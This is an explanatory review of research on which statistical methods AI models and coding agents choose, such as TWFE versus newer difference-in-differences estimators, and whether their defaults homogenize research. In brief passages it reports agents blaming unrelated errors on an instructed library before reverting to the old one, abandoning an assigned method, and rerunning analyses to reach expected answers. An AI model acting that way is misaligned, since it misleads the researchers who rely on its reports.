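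Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to teenage employment between 2001 and 2007, when the federal minimum wage stayed at $5.15 and states raised their own at different times. A TWFE regression with separate year constants for each region showed no harm to employment. Estimates from their method, adjusted for differences between places, showed that higher minimum wages tended to reduce teenage employment.

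However, their test of parallel trends in the years before the increases rejected the assumption, so they advised readers to treat the findings with care. The newer estimator avoids forbidden comparisons, but it doesn't help if employment in the states that raised their wages was already following a different trend.

The two methods can also give estimates that agree in direction but differ in size. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*, a tutorial in R, uses 1,745 counties from the same period, 1,417 of which had no state increase. The TWFE estimate was a third smaller than the one from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method.

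### How often the estimator changes published results

An example built to make TWFE fail can't show how often it fails in practice. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to search ten economics journals for studies of staggered policies with public data and code. The agents reproduced 1,430 regressions from 116 papers and re-estimated each with the newer methods. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) applied the same procedure to 355 regressions from 40 papers in two business journals. Both studies left out comparisons in which a few units dominated the estimate.

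| Field and newer method | Correlation with TWFE | Opposite sign | Opposite sign and significantly different | Average standard error, relative to TWFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, group-time | 0.89 | 14.9% | 3.9% | 1.40 |
| Economics, imputation | 0.93 | 12.0% | 2.8% | 1.09 |
| Business, group-time | 0.61 | 25.1% | 10.2% | 1.61 |
| Business, imputation | 0.70 | 18.0% | 7.2% | 1.30 |

Some of the reversals in economics are noise. Hull's comparisons include estimates for the periods before adoption, when the policy should have no effect and the sign is largely due to chance. Without those estimates, the shares with opposite signs fall to 12.3% and 8.2%. Hull also fitted a statistical model to separate noise from real disagreement. It implies that TWFE gives a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign in 2.4% of cases when judged against the group-time method, or 0.7% when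 judged against imputation.

Negative weights were small in most of the economics papers, making up only 1.4% of the total absolute weight in the median regression. The risk of a sign reversal also varied with the data as the small example suggests. When the share of units that never adopted the policy was ten percentage points higher, sign reversals were 2 points less common under imputation. When the share that had the policy from the start was ten points higher, they were 7.3 points more common under the group-time method.

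The business results are worse for TWFE but less certain. The disagreements were concentrated in a few papers, in datasets where units enter and leave, and in studies where every unit was eventually treated. The correlation between the quantities that TWFE and imputation estimate ranges from 0.48 to 0.92, depending on which single paper is left out.

Both studies excluded regressions with time-varying controls, which are common in practice. Proserpio separately tested 12 papers that use such regressions, including the published controls in the imputation method. The imputation and TWFE estimates had a correlation of 0.99 and differed in sign in 3% of comparisons.

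These figures may understate the risk for a new analysis. In economics papers published since 2021, reversals under the group-time method were 16 percentage points less common than in earlier papers. Hull thinks authors may have responded to the warnings, for instance by running both methods before publishing. A model that writes a TWFE regression for a new dataset won't detect a reversal unless it also runs the group-time method.

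The newer methods have larger standard errors, so they are more likely to miss a real effect. Hull takes no position on whether the reversal rates are low enough to dismiss concerns about TWFE. A default to TWFE would usually do little harm in economics if the question is only the direction of an effect, but the harm could be much greater if the size matters or if nearly every unit eventually adopts the policy.

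### Why this case tests popularity bias

Decades of papers, course notes and code already used TWFE when Goodman-Bacon, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, and Callaway and Sant'Anna released the first versions of their papers in 2018. The newer methods then spread quickly. *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2019) was a plain guide for people whose colleagues or referees had asked for the new analysis. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) summarized the research and gave practitioners concrete recommendations. By March 2026, Callaway and Sant'Anna's paper had 10,750 citations on Google Scholar, and several teams had written packages for the method in R, Stata and Python.

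If a model's default depends on the total amount of text about policy evaluation, the model would probably still choose TWFE. If the default depends more on recent text, or on text about staggered policies in particular, the model might choose a newer method. The method a model chooses here can therefore help show which kind of exposure matters.

Simple counts of mentions would be hard to interpret, though. The R tutorial, like much of the newer teaching material, runs a TWFE regression to show its limitations before introducing Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. A search for TWFE code would count that page as exposure to TWFE, even though the page warns against it. Training on such pages could teach a model either to avoid the regression or to begin every analysis with it.

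TWFE also suits many datasets. It works well when every treated unit adopts the policy on the same date, and adequately when effects are stable. Fewer than 10% of the TWFE papers in de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's survey had staggered adoption. A high rate of TWFE use would therefore be evidence of a language model's bias toward popular methods if the data had staggered adoption, growing effects and few never-treated units.

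### What agents choose

The most direct observation comes from *Claude Code 45* (Cunningham, 2026), a newsletter post about AI agents and the minimum wage. It describes papers that agents at the Social Catalyst Lab wrote entirely on their own. The agents often chose difference-in-differences, and when they did, they ran "a lot of Callaway and Sant'Anna".

This suggests that a model's default can change as more is written about a newer method. TWFE had a much longer history, yet these agents often used something else. But the post gives no counts, and it doesn't describe the agents' instructions, which may have recommended the newer method. The agents may also have read current guides while they worked. This observation therefore can't show that changes in the training data caused the choice.

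Most of the post is about Cunningham's own experiment, which tested something different. He gave 300 agents the same data on employment and minimum wages, in two waves of 150. Every agent read a summary of a guide to difference-in-differences that warned about TWFE. A third of the agents also read a short text citing four papers that found job losses, another third read one citing four papers that found no effect, and the rest read neither text.

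In the first wave, Cunningham told the agents to use only Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, and the three groups produced similar ranges of estimates. In the second wave, they could choose that method, imputation or TWFE. The agents that had read about job losses chose TWFE about 24 percentage points more often than the others, despite the warning. Their estimates were also more negative on average.

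Forbidden comparisons were not the main reason for the more negative estimates. When Cunningham ran both methods on the same years of data, the results were nearly identical, which he attributes partly to the large number of never-treated states. The agents that switched to TWFE had also changed the years they covered and, in most cases, the treatment variable. TWFE can use periods that span a federal increase, but Callaway and Sant'Anna's method can't, because the increase can leave no untreated states for comparison. These agents used 21.6 years of data on average, compared with 17.1 for the same group in the first wave. Most of them also replaced the yes-or-no indicator for a wage increase with the level of the minimum wage, which changes what the coefficient measures.

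The choice of estimator therefore affected which data and policy definition an agent could use. A later post, *Claude Code 50*, reports that some agents, according to their logs, ran a model, looked at the result and then decided to try something different. An agent working this way may choose TWFE because it allows more ways to reach an expected answer, a reason unrelated to popularity.

Cunningham named the estimators, so the experiment doesn't show which one agents use when none is named. Studies that left the method open are more relevant to that question, but they don't answer it. In *InterveneBench* (2026), models designing studies of real policies tended to default to difference-in-differences or to instrumental variables, another method for estimating effects, and to overlook matching, which pairs similar units. But only three test cases called for matching, and the benchmark compares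 broad designs, not estimators within a design. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), TWFE appeared in 75% of Claude Code's analyses and in half of those by human teams, but the data did not concern a staggered policy.

No published study appears to have given models data from a staggered policy without naming an estimator and then counted which estimators they used. Researchers could run such a test cheaply by simulating a larger version of the example with E, L and N, so that they know the true effects, and sending the same short request many times. They could then vary the number of never-treated units and how fast the effects grow. Comparing how often a model uses TWFE when the regression is safe and when it is misleading would show whether the model is responding to the data or using TWFE out of habit.

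### Six packages, one estimator

A model that chooses Callaway and Sant'Anna's method still has to choose a package. For *Six Packages, One Estimator*, Cunningham (2026) had Claude Code write 96 scripts to compare six packages for this method on the same data. The data cover the spread of public mental health centres across 5,172 Brazilian municipalities from 2002 to 2016, and the outcome is the homicide rate. Each package ran 16 versions of the analysis, which differed only in their covariates, the characteristics of municipalities that the method adjusts for. The table shows three versions for five of the packages.

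| Package | Language | No covariates | Population variable only | Three economic covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did | R | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| ddml | R | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| differences | Python | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| csdid | Stata | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.34 |
| csdid2 | Stata | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The packages agreed almost exactly without covariates, but with the population variable, the largest estimate was about two and a half times the smallest. The sixth package, diff-diff, also agreed without covariates, but its results were unusable in most other versions.

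The population variable caused most of the trouble. Its values were around 10 billion, while other variables, such as the rural share of the population, were below 1. To adjust for covariates, the packages fit one model to predict which municipalities adopt the policy and another to predict how the outcome would have changed without it. Fitting either model requires inverting a matrix built from the covariates. Computers store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so when the columns differ this much in scale, rounding errors can be larger than the values from the smaller columns and make the inverse meaningless.

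The R package `did` checks for this problem and drops any comparison that fails the check. In nine of the 16 versions, every comparison failed, and the package returned an effect of exactly zero with no warning or error message. The zero had no standard error beside it, which would alert a careful reader.

Putting all covariates on the same scale removed the zeros. In one version, the estimate from the `did` package rose from 0 to 0.72. The packages still disagreed because a few municipalities had such extreme populations that the model could predict almost perfectly whether they adopted the policy. Each package handles such cases differently. When Cunningham left out the population variable, the five packages' estimates were within 0.08 of each other.

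The audit used one dataset with an unusually troublesome variable, so it doesn't show how often packages disagree in ordinary work. The packages also don't all implement quite the same estimator. By default, did and csdid adjust for covariates with different formulas, which can legitimately give different answers on a finite dataset. But someone who had asked only for "Callaway and Sant'Anna" would probably not know that the package's default had determined the formula.

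*How csdid compares with other DiD Stata commands* (2026), by csdid's developers, reports similar differences among several newer estimators. When every unit appears in every period and there are no covariates, most commands give the same estimates, though their standard errors can differ. When some observations are missing, the commands can average the group-time effects with different weights. Csdid weights each group by its share of the population, while the imputation command weights it by the number of treated observations in the data. The two commands can then report different overall effects even if both estimate every group-time effect correctly.

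## Method choice in statistics and other sciences

Showing that popularity explains a poor choice of method requires a record of the choice, evidence that another method would have been better, and a measure of how common each method was in the training data. Several studies on topics other than staggered adoption have recorded which methods models used when they weren't told which to use. None of them counted the methods in the training data, so their evidence about the effect of popularity is indirect.

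### Choosing a research design

Before choosing an estimator, a researcher needs a research design, which is the strategy for separating an effect from a coincidence. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests whether a model can choose one, using 174 questions about 139 datasets from 73 research papers, mostly in political science, and three textbooks. For each question, GPT-5.3 received the data, descriptions of the variables and a tool for running Python. It had to specify a design in detail and estimate the effect, and the researchers scored the two parts separately.

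The questions required three main designs besides difference-in-differences. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won and barely lost. The second design uses an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. For example, researchers can mail voting reminders at random to test whether voting once makes people more likely to vote again. The third design adjusts for recorded differences between treated and untreated people and assumes that no other differences matter.

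| Correct design | Questions | Chose the right design | Got every detail right | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 63 | 40 | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 42 | 5 | 21.0% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 19 | 8 | 50.1% |
| Adjustment for recorded differences | 40 | 16 | 12 | 4.0% |
| All, including one randomized trial | 174 | 141 (81.0%) | 66 (37.9%) | 13.5% |

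Sawarni and colleagues conclude that models can recognize the broad design but struggle with its details. But the 37.9% figure makes the model look worse than it was. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, the model called the effect at the cutoff a "local" average effect where the answer key said "conditional". Many economists use "local" in this sense, and the label doesn't change the calculation. Overall, 83% of the estimates fell within the reference confidence interval, and only two were statistically significant in the wrong direction.

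In 24 of the 33 cases where the model chose the wrong design, it treated data on home visits to infants as a randomized trial. The researchers suspect that the word "assignment" in the questions caused this. The model may also have recognized the data, because the programme behind them, the Infant Health and Development Program, began as a randomized trial. In that case, exposure to one famous dataset would have caused the mistakes, not the popularity of a method.

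The other mistakes are more relevant to default choices. GPT-5.3 missed a difference-in-differences or instrumental variable design seven times, and each time it adjusted for recorded differences instead. One question was how having more sisters affects men's views on gender roles. The published study used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, which is close to random. GPT-5.3 used no instrument and treated men with many sisters and men with few as comparable.

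Adjustment is very common in research code, so popularity could explain these seven cases, but they are a small share of the 89 questions that called for those two designs. A model could also choose adjustment because it fails to identify an instrument and has few other options.

The benchmark is less informative about the choice of estimator. Sawarni and colleagues regard that choice as largely technical once the design is settled, and they give two-way fixed effects (TWFE) as their example for difference-in-differences. If a reference script used TWFE for a policy with staggered adoption, a model could lose points for using a more suitable estimator. Sawarni and colleagues also acknowledge that the answer key has only one design per question, even though a question can have several defensible ones.

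### Twenty scripts for one competition

A 2016 competition provides a better standard for judging a choice of method, because the organizers knew the true effects. They took 58 characteristics of people in a real study, then simulated who received a treatment and what their outcomes were. Each team of statisticians had to write one script to analyse 7,700 such datasets without seeing them in advance.

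In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the competition's instructions and had it write 20 separate scripts. The instructions did not name a method, but they included warnings that relationships could be nonlinear, that effects could vary, and that some untreated people might not resemble anyone in the treated group.

Eleven of the scripts used weighting, which estimates each person's probability of treatment, p, from their characteristics. To find the effect on treated people, it gives each untreated person a weight of p/(1 − p), so that the untreated group resembles the treated one. An untreated person with a p of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a p of 0.8 gets a weight of 4. At 0.999 the weight is 999, so a few people can dominate the estimate. Some of the scripts used an augmented version that also predicts the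 outcome.

Eight scripts used causal forests, which average many decision trees that split people into groups with different treatment effects. The remaining script and two of the weighting scripts failed to run. None of the 20 scripts used Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which predicts outcomes by adding up many small trees and then compares each person's predicted outcomes with and without treatment.

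The researchers measured each script's root mean squared error in standard deviations of the outcome. On this scale, an effect of 0.8 counts as large. The eight causal forest scripts had errors comparable to those of middle-ranked human entries, but their confidence intervals contained the true effect less often than most of the experts' did. Five of the nine weighting scripts that ran had errors of 3.07, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion.

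A single very large error could account for each of these huge figures, because the measure squares each error before averaging. In the worst script, the average error was about 1/83 of the root mean squared error. If one dataset out of 7,700 produced all the error, the ratio would be 1/88, though large positive and negative errors that cancel out could give a similar ratio. The script with a root mean squared error of 3.07, by contrast, had an average error of −2.8, so it was wrong in the same direction on most datasets.

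The error also varied far more among Codex's scripts than among the experts' entries. Its standard deviation was 0.029 for the experts' entries and 709 for Codex's scripts, even after Perrett and colleagues removed the two worst scripts. The same request could therefore produce a respectable analysis or a useless one, depending partly on which method Codex used.

Some of this difference comes from how the methods were implemented. All the causal forest scripts used `grf`, a package written by specialists, while the weighting scripts implemented the method from scratch and contained mistakes. Perrett and colleagues say their results are not a criticism of weighting itself. For these scripts, loading an established package might have helped more than changing the method. Amplifying's finding that newer Claude models write more custom code is therefore a concern for statistics too.

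Codex may have overlooked a better method. Perrett and colleagues say that BART has consistently been a top performer on this kind of task, and no Codex script matched the best human entries. But their coauthor Jennifer Hill proposed BART for estimating effects in 2011 and helped to run the competition, so the recommendation is not neutral. No one tested whether Codex would have coded BART correctly.

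The age of the methods can't explain why Codex didn't use BART. The main paper on causal forests appeared in 2018, seven years after Hill's, yet Codex used causal forests in eight scripts. Causal forests may be more common in recent tutorials, or `grf` may be easier to use.

For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 scientists, 11 of whom said they checked generated code by running it and looking at the output. Users who check this way would notice an effect of several billion standard deviations but miss a plausible estimate from an unsuitable method. The scientists often used models to find functions in languages and libraries they barely knew, so they may also have been unaware of alternative methods.

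### Targeted learning and double machine learning

Besides BART, targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) has been a consistent top performer in these competitions, according to *Application of targeted maximum likelihood estimation in public health and epidemiological studies* (Smith, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). Perrett and colleagues mention no Codex script that used TMLE. Comparing TMLE with a similar method, double machine learning, would be a useful test of whether exposure determines a model's default.

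TMLE starts with a model that predicts the outcome from the treatment and people's characteristics, then corrects those predictions using a second model, which estimates the probability of treatment. Suppose a coin flip decided who received a treatment, so everyone's probability of treatment was 0.5. The two groups were the same size, and the average outcome was 13 for treated people and 8 for untreated people, a difference of 5. A poor outcome model predicts 10 and 8, a difference of only 2.

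In its simplest form, TMLE multiplies each prediction error by 1/0.5 = 2 for treated people and by −2 for untreated people. The size of the correction is

[2 × (13 − 10) − 2 × (8 − 8)] / (2² + 2²) = 0.75

The corrected predictions are 10 + 2 × 0.75 = 11.5 and 8 − 2 × 0.75 = 6.5, so the estimated effect is 5. The correction worked because the treatment probabilities were right, even though the outcome model was wrong. In large samples, TMLE is accurate if either model is right, a property called double robustness. If both are wrong, the estimate can be poor, as *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* points out. That study also kept the estimated probabilities between 0.025 and 0.975. With these limits, the p/(1 − p) weight from the competition could not exceed 39.

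Double machine learning also uses two models. One predicts the outcome from people's characteristics without using the treatment, and the other predicts the treatment. The method subtracts each prediction from the actual value and measures how closely the two sets of differences vary together. It fits the models on some people's data and makes predictions for others, so a model can't memorize the data it predicts.

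Take the same example, and suppose the first model predicts an outcome of 9 for everyone. The leftover outcomes are then 4 for treated people and −1 for untreated people, and the leftover treatments are 0.5 and −0.5. The estimated effect is

[0.5 × 4 + (−0.5) × (−1)] / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 5

Both methods recover the correct effect, and a researcher could defend either one for many questions, so a model that always used double machine learning would not necessarily be making a mistake. But if two methods suit a task about equally well, something else must explain a strong preference for one, and exposure during training is an obvious candidate.

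Smith and colleagues found 81 observational studies in public health research that had used TMLE by May 2022, 58 of which had appeared since the start of 2019. No more than five appeared in any year up to 2017, compared with 21 in 2021. At first, most of the studies had an author from the laboratory of Mark van der Laan, who developed the method with Daniel Rubin in 2006. The laboratory's share fell to 6 of the 12 studies in 2019 and 5 of the 21 in 2021.

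The researchers credit this growth to software packages, tutorials and the involvement of experts. Half of the studies used one R package, `tmle`, and authors began citing tutorials in 2016, shortly before the number of studies rose. This timing fits their explanation, but the review covers only studies that used TMLE, so it can't show how many researchers would have used another method without the package or tutorials.

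The same tutorials and code could also make a method more familiar to language models. *Machine learning in causal inference for epidemiology* says that TMLE is becoming the most widely used doubly robust method, so it is not clearly neglected compared with double machine learning. The idea that models prefer double machine learning remains an untested hypothesis.

TMLE and double machine learning would allow a fairly precise test, because a model's exposure to each probably depends on the programming language and the subject. In the review, 77 of the 81 studies used R, so TMLE may be less familiar in Python. Economists developed double machine learning, so it may be more common in text about wages than in text about patients. Researchers could give a model the same simulated data with different variable names and ask for code in R or Python. If the model's preferred method changed with the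 names or the language while the data stayed the same, suitability could not explain the change.

### Consumer demand, with and without running code

A model's choice can also depend on whether it can try out a method. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write programs that predict the market shares of 24 products from their prices and other characteristics, without naming a method. The model could not run any code in one version of the task, while in the other it was an agent that could run Python on the data for up to 20 rounds.

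Economists usually approach this problem with a logit model, which gives each product a score, v, and turns the scores into market shares:

share of product j = exp(vⱼ) / (1 + sum of exp(vₖ) over all products)

The 1 stands for consumers who buy none of the products. In an ordinary logit, the score is a weighted sum of the product's characteristics. A heterogeneous logit averages over consumers with different tastes, while a flexible-utility logit makes the score a nonlinear function of the characteristics, estimated from the data.

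The researchers simulated 200 sets of 100 markets in which consumers had different tastes and scores followed curves. Without running code, Sonnet 5.5 wrote heterogeneous logits in 59% of cases, while the agent wrote flexible-utility logits in 83%. The table shows each approach's errors relative to a simple model that gives every product the same share and has an error of 1. Price elasticities measure how strongly a product's share responds to its own price or to a competitor's.

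| Method | Market shares | Response to own price | Response to competitors' prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 without running code | 0.871 | 0.653 | 0.884 |
| Ordinary logit, fitted by the researchers | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.267 |
| Mixed logit, fitted by the researchers | 0.140 | 0.310 | 0.416 |
| Sonnet 5.5 as an agent | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.106 |

Mixed logit is a standard heterogeneous logit, so the third row suggests how well the language model's usual choice could have done if fitted properly. On market shares, most of the agent's advantage seems to come from fitting its model at all. Of the 200 programs that Sonnet 5.5 wrote without running code, only one successfully estimated its parameters from the data, while 167 used fixed or default values and 32 failed. Switching from a heterogeneous to a flexible model would account for much less of the improvement, roughly the difference between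 0.140 and 0.026.

The table also shows that which model is suitable depends on the question. Mixed logit predicted market shares better than ordinary logit did, but it was worse at predicting the response to competitors' prices. Someone studying a merger might care most about that response, and would then have a good reason to use the simpler model.

Feedback probably contributed to the agent's different choices, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because the agent also worked at a high effort setting, while the version without code execution used the lowest settings available. Fudenberg and colleagues ran a similar comparison on lotteries, where the task was to predict the sure payment that people value as much as a gamble. On simulated data, Sonnet 5.5 used rank-dependent utility, a standard family of economic models, in 92% of the programs it wrote without running code and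 in 10% of those it wrote as an agent.

In the lottery task, they also tried high effort without code execution. Prediction error relative to a simple baseline fell from 0.328 to 0.087, compared with 0.025 for the agent. About four-fifths of the agent's improvement was therefore possible without feedback. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the extra effort changed the choice of method.

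The agent did not always prefer a flexible method. On real data about breakfast cereals, it used an ordinary logit with a separate constant for each product in 23 of 25 programs. On real lottery choices, both versions used rank-dependent utility every time and predicted about equally well. A fixed habit would not explain why the agent's choices depended on the data. However, both real datasets are public, so the model may have remembered how economists usually analyse them, in which case exposure led to a reasonable choice.

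The wording of the request also affected which model the agent chose. When the researchers told the agent to act as an econometrician and select an economic model of risk preferences, its use of rank-dependent utility on the simulated lotteries rose from 10% to 58%. Its predictions of real choices remained about as accurate as before.

### Familiar tools despite written instructions

In the examples so far, the model was free to choose the method. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes agents that used familiar tools even when instructed otherwise. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned four machine-learning research projects, and Claude Code carried them out. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper at a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

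One of the failed projects involved Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers use to study teamwork between AI systems. The agent was instructed to search for the latest version of the game's software, but it skipped the search and installed a well-known DeepMind library that nobody maintains any more. After the researchers told it to use an alternative, it sometimes blamed unrelated errors on the new library and switched back to the old one.

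Claude Code also kept using an outdated command for Modal, a cloud computing service, even though it had the current documentation. In the project that succeeded, it at first loaded a safety dataset as if the data had only the usual prompt and response columns, ignoring a separate column with the context for each prompt.

Trehan and Chopra attribute these mistakes to the training data. The Hanabi case supports this most strongly, because the agent returned to the old library after receiving a working alternative. But the researchers had no access to that data, and they report examples without counting how often each problem occurred. They also found that agents lost track of earlier decisions during long sessions. An agent that has lost track of an instruction may use a familiar tool, just as it would have without the instruction.

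In another of their examples, the choice itself is harder to call a mistake. An agent rewrote a system called Dreamer in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, although the original used TensorFlow. The prompt had asked for modern practices, so PyTorch was a reasonable choice. But the agent introduced errors, including one that replaced the system's rewards with zeros. As a result, the new version performed 95% below published results, which made the planned comparison meaningless.

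In the remaining project, the agent abandoned the method it was supposed to test, a system that searches through possible future actions and learns from the search. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of its steps, so the agent replaced the search with a standard actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another judges them. The new program could run within the time limit. Familiarity may have influenced which replacement the agent chose, but it gave efficiency as its reason.

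## Whether shared defaults narrow the methods in use

When many researchers rely on the same few models, one model's default can become the usual method of a whole field. This could lead to homogenization, where many analyses together use a narrower range of methods or tools. Even if each of a hundred analyses uses a defensible method, they could all share one weakness. Some researchers fear that the process reinforces itself, because users publish code containing the options that models favour, and developers train later models on that code.

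### A simple model of the loop

Let s be the popular method's share of the new code published in one round of training. People write half of the code and always use the popular method 60% of the time. Models write the other half. They learn s from the previous round and then square the odds, as preference training or a low temperature can do. The next round's share is

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

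In the first round, the models square the odds of 60:40 to get 36:16, so they use the popular method 69% of the time. Averaging that with the human 60% gives 65%. The next two rounds give 68% and 71%. The share eventually settles at 75%, because the models then square odds of 3:1 to get 9:1 and use the popular method 90% of the time, and the average of 90% and the human 60% is 75%.

The limit depends heavily on how much of the new code people write.

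| Human share of new code | Popular share of all new code, in the end | Models' own use of the popular method |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 64% | 76% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 25% | 89% | 98% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Without the squaring, the popular share would stay at 60% in the first three rows and the last. Training on code written by models therefore doesn't shift the average by itself, although in a finite sample a rare method could still disappear by chance. Even if sharpening were so strong that models used the popular method every time, the share would reach only 80% as long as people wrote half of the code and kept their habits.

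The most doubtful assumption is that people keep their habits. If they copied the previous round's mix instead, the popular method's share would climb toward 100%. They might have reason to copy it, since models tend to write more reliable code in common languages.

People might also abandon the popular method. Suppose its share of human code drops from 60% to 40% after the loop has settled at 75%. The popular method then keeps its majority for three more rounds, loses it in the fourth, and ends at 25%, because the squaring now favours the newer method. If people write only a quarter of the code, however, the popular method stays at about 81%, even though most human code no longer uses it. With squared odds, a method can keep its majority in this way only when models write more than half of the new code.

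Real developers train on old code as well as new, which would slow the change without changing the limit. They could also filter the data or give some of it more weight, which would change the limit. The calculation treats every request alike, but details in a request can make a model use the rarer method.

Nobody knows how much published scientific code comes from models. In Anthropic's survey, researchers who used coding agents produced more working papers and grant proposals than colleagues in the same field and at a similar career stage. Agent users may therefore account for a larger share of published code than of researchers. But early adopters may have been more productive before they started using agents.

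### Naming style in research code

The best evidence that models are already changing public code comes from the names programmers give to functions and variables. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined naming styles in 22,074 GitHub projects linked to research papers from early 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. The share of Python function names in snake_case, which joins words with underscores, as in `max_length`, rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025.

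To find out what models prefer, the researchers had several of them solve programming-contest problems and compared their code with human solutions from before 2020. The models used snake_case more and gave functions longer names, and both habits also became more common on GitHub. Most models avoided single-letter variable names and variable names ending in digits, and both kinds of name became rarer on GitHub.

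The match is suggestive, but some of the trends began before language models were widely used. Xu and colleagues think models probably accelerated the trends, but they did not estimate how much of the GitHub code came from models. If people had kept writing 40.7% of function names in snake_case and models had used it for every name, models would have had to write about 15% of the names to cause the whole rise. That is plausible, but so are other causes, such as the spread of automatic style checkers. In C and C++, fewer naming habits showed a clear trend.

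A change in naming style is also weak evidence about statistical methods. Python's official style guide recommends snake_case for functions, so models and people may be moving toward the same written standard. Renaming a variable leaves an estimate unchanged, whereas replacing the estimator may change it.

Another result from the same study suggests that the simple model overstates the loop. The researchers compared programs using Jaccard similarity, the number of words that appear in both programs divided by the number that appear in either. Python programs that GPT-4.1 wrote from scratch had a similarity of 0.33 to human solutions, compared with 0.54 when it revised a working human solution. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 0.35 and 0.84. A model that revises code thus keeps much of what a person wrote, and perhaps the person's method too. If so, revised code would carry less of the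 model's default than the calculation assumes.

### Twenty runs against twenty teams

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against homogenization. It builds on an earlier project in which 73 human research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

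Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 independent runs, in which it wrote a plan, ran the analysis and stated a conclusion. The researchers compared these runs with 20 randomly chosen human teams. The table shows the percentage of teams or runs that made each choice at least once.

| Choice | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
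|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects (TWFE) | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Multilevel model of countries and years | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| The 13 rich countries of the original study | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Several Eastern European countries | 25% | 10% | 5% |

A multilevel model treats people as members of groups, here countries in particular years, and estimates how much the groups vary. Counting every kind of multilevel model makes the contrast much larger. They account for 52% of the human specifications, 8% of Claude Code's and none of Codex's. (A specification is one complete set of choices that produces an estimate.)

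Codex used ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard linear regression, in 95% of its runs and never used logit, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each of them in 70% of its runs. Of the human specifications, 8% used OLS and 62% used logit.

The researchers measured variety across all choices by coding 174 decisions for every specification and calculating the Jaccard similarity between pairs. Suppose one specification uses OLS, the 2006 survey and the number of immigrants already in a country. Another uses OLS, the 2006 survey, the number of new arrivals and an adjustment for national income. Together they contain five distinct decisions and share two of them, so their similarity is 0.4.

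The median similarity between two Codex specifications was 0.70, compared with about 0.45 between two human specifications or two Claude Code specifications. By this measure, Claude Code was about as varied as the human teams, and Codex was clearly less varied. The two agents also resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the human teams (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex), although different companies developed them.

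### Why Alizadeh and colleagues see no collapse

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the two agents, Claude Code and Codex, did not converge on a single way of analysing the data. Claude Code produced 1,058 valid estimates over its 20 runs, Codex produced 359, and the human teams produced 342. No agent specification matched a human one on all 174 decisions. Both agents planned checks that none of the sampled human plans mentioned, such as repeating the analysis with one country left out each time.

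The agents' results were also close to those of the human teams. For most of the seven outcomes, an agent's estimates did not differ significantly from the teams' estimates. Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3, compared with 8 of 72 human teams.

The claim that Codex matched human diversity rests mainly on the number of specifications, which is a poor measure of variety. An agent can write fifty specifications that differ only in which country they leave out. The largest set of identical specifications had 3 members among the human teams, 18 for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. The agents' sets were larger mostly because the agents repeated checks on one preferred specification.

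An earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, described Claude Code as nearly three times as diverse as Codex or the human teams. The later version says that Claude Code produced nearly three times as many specifications, which is what the ratio measures. The study has also appeared as *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*. The TWFE figures in the econometric example come from that version, so they and the figures here are not independent evidence.

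Whether the agents narrowed the choice of methods depends on whether one run is compared with one team or all the runs with all the teams. One run of Claude Code tried more specifications than a typical human team, so a researcher working alone might see more alternatives by using it. But 20 runs of either agent left out options that appeared among the 20 human teams. Of the 174 decisions, 32 appeared only in human specifications. These included the use of six Eastern European countries and a family of methods for combining survey answers into one score.

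The instructions probably explain some of these differences. They told the agents to focus on advanced welfare-state democracies, which may be why the agents seldom included Eastern Europe. They also said that participants already knew TWFE from replicating an earlier study, so the agents' use of TWFE is not purely a default. The prompt also explained that the organizers wanted to see how analytical choices lead to different results, which may have encouraged variety.

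The agents also had web access. They were told not to consult earlier results, but they could read about statistical methods while planning, so some of the variety in their methods may have come from what they read. Results from one dataset under these conditions can't show whether agents narrow research in general. The study also didn't test whether multilevel models would have suited these data better.

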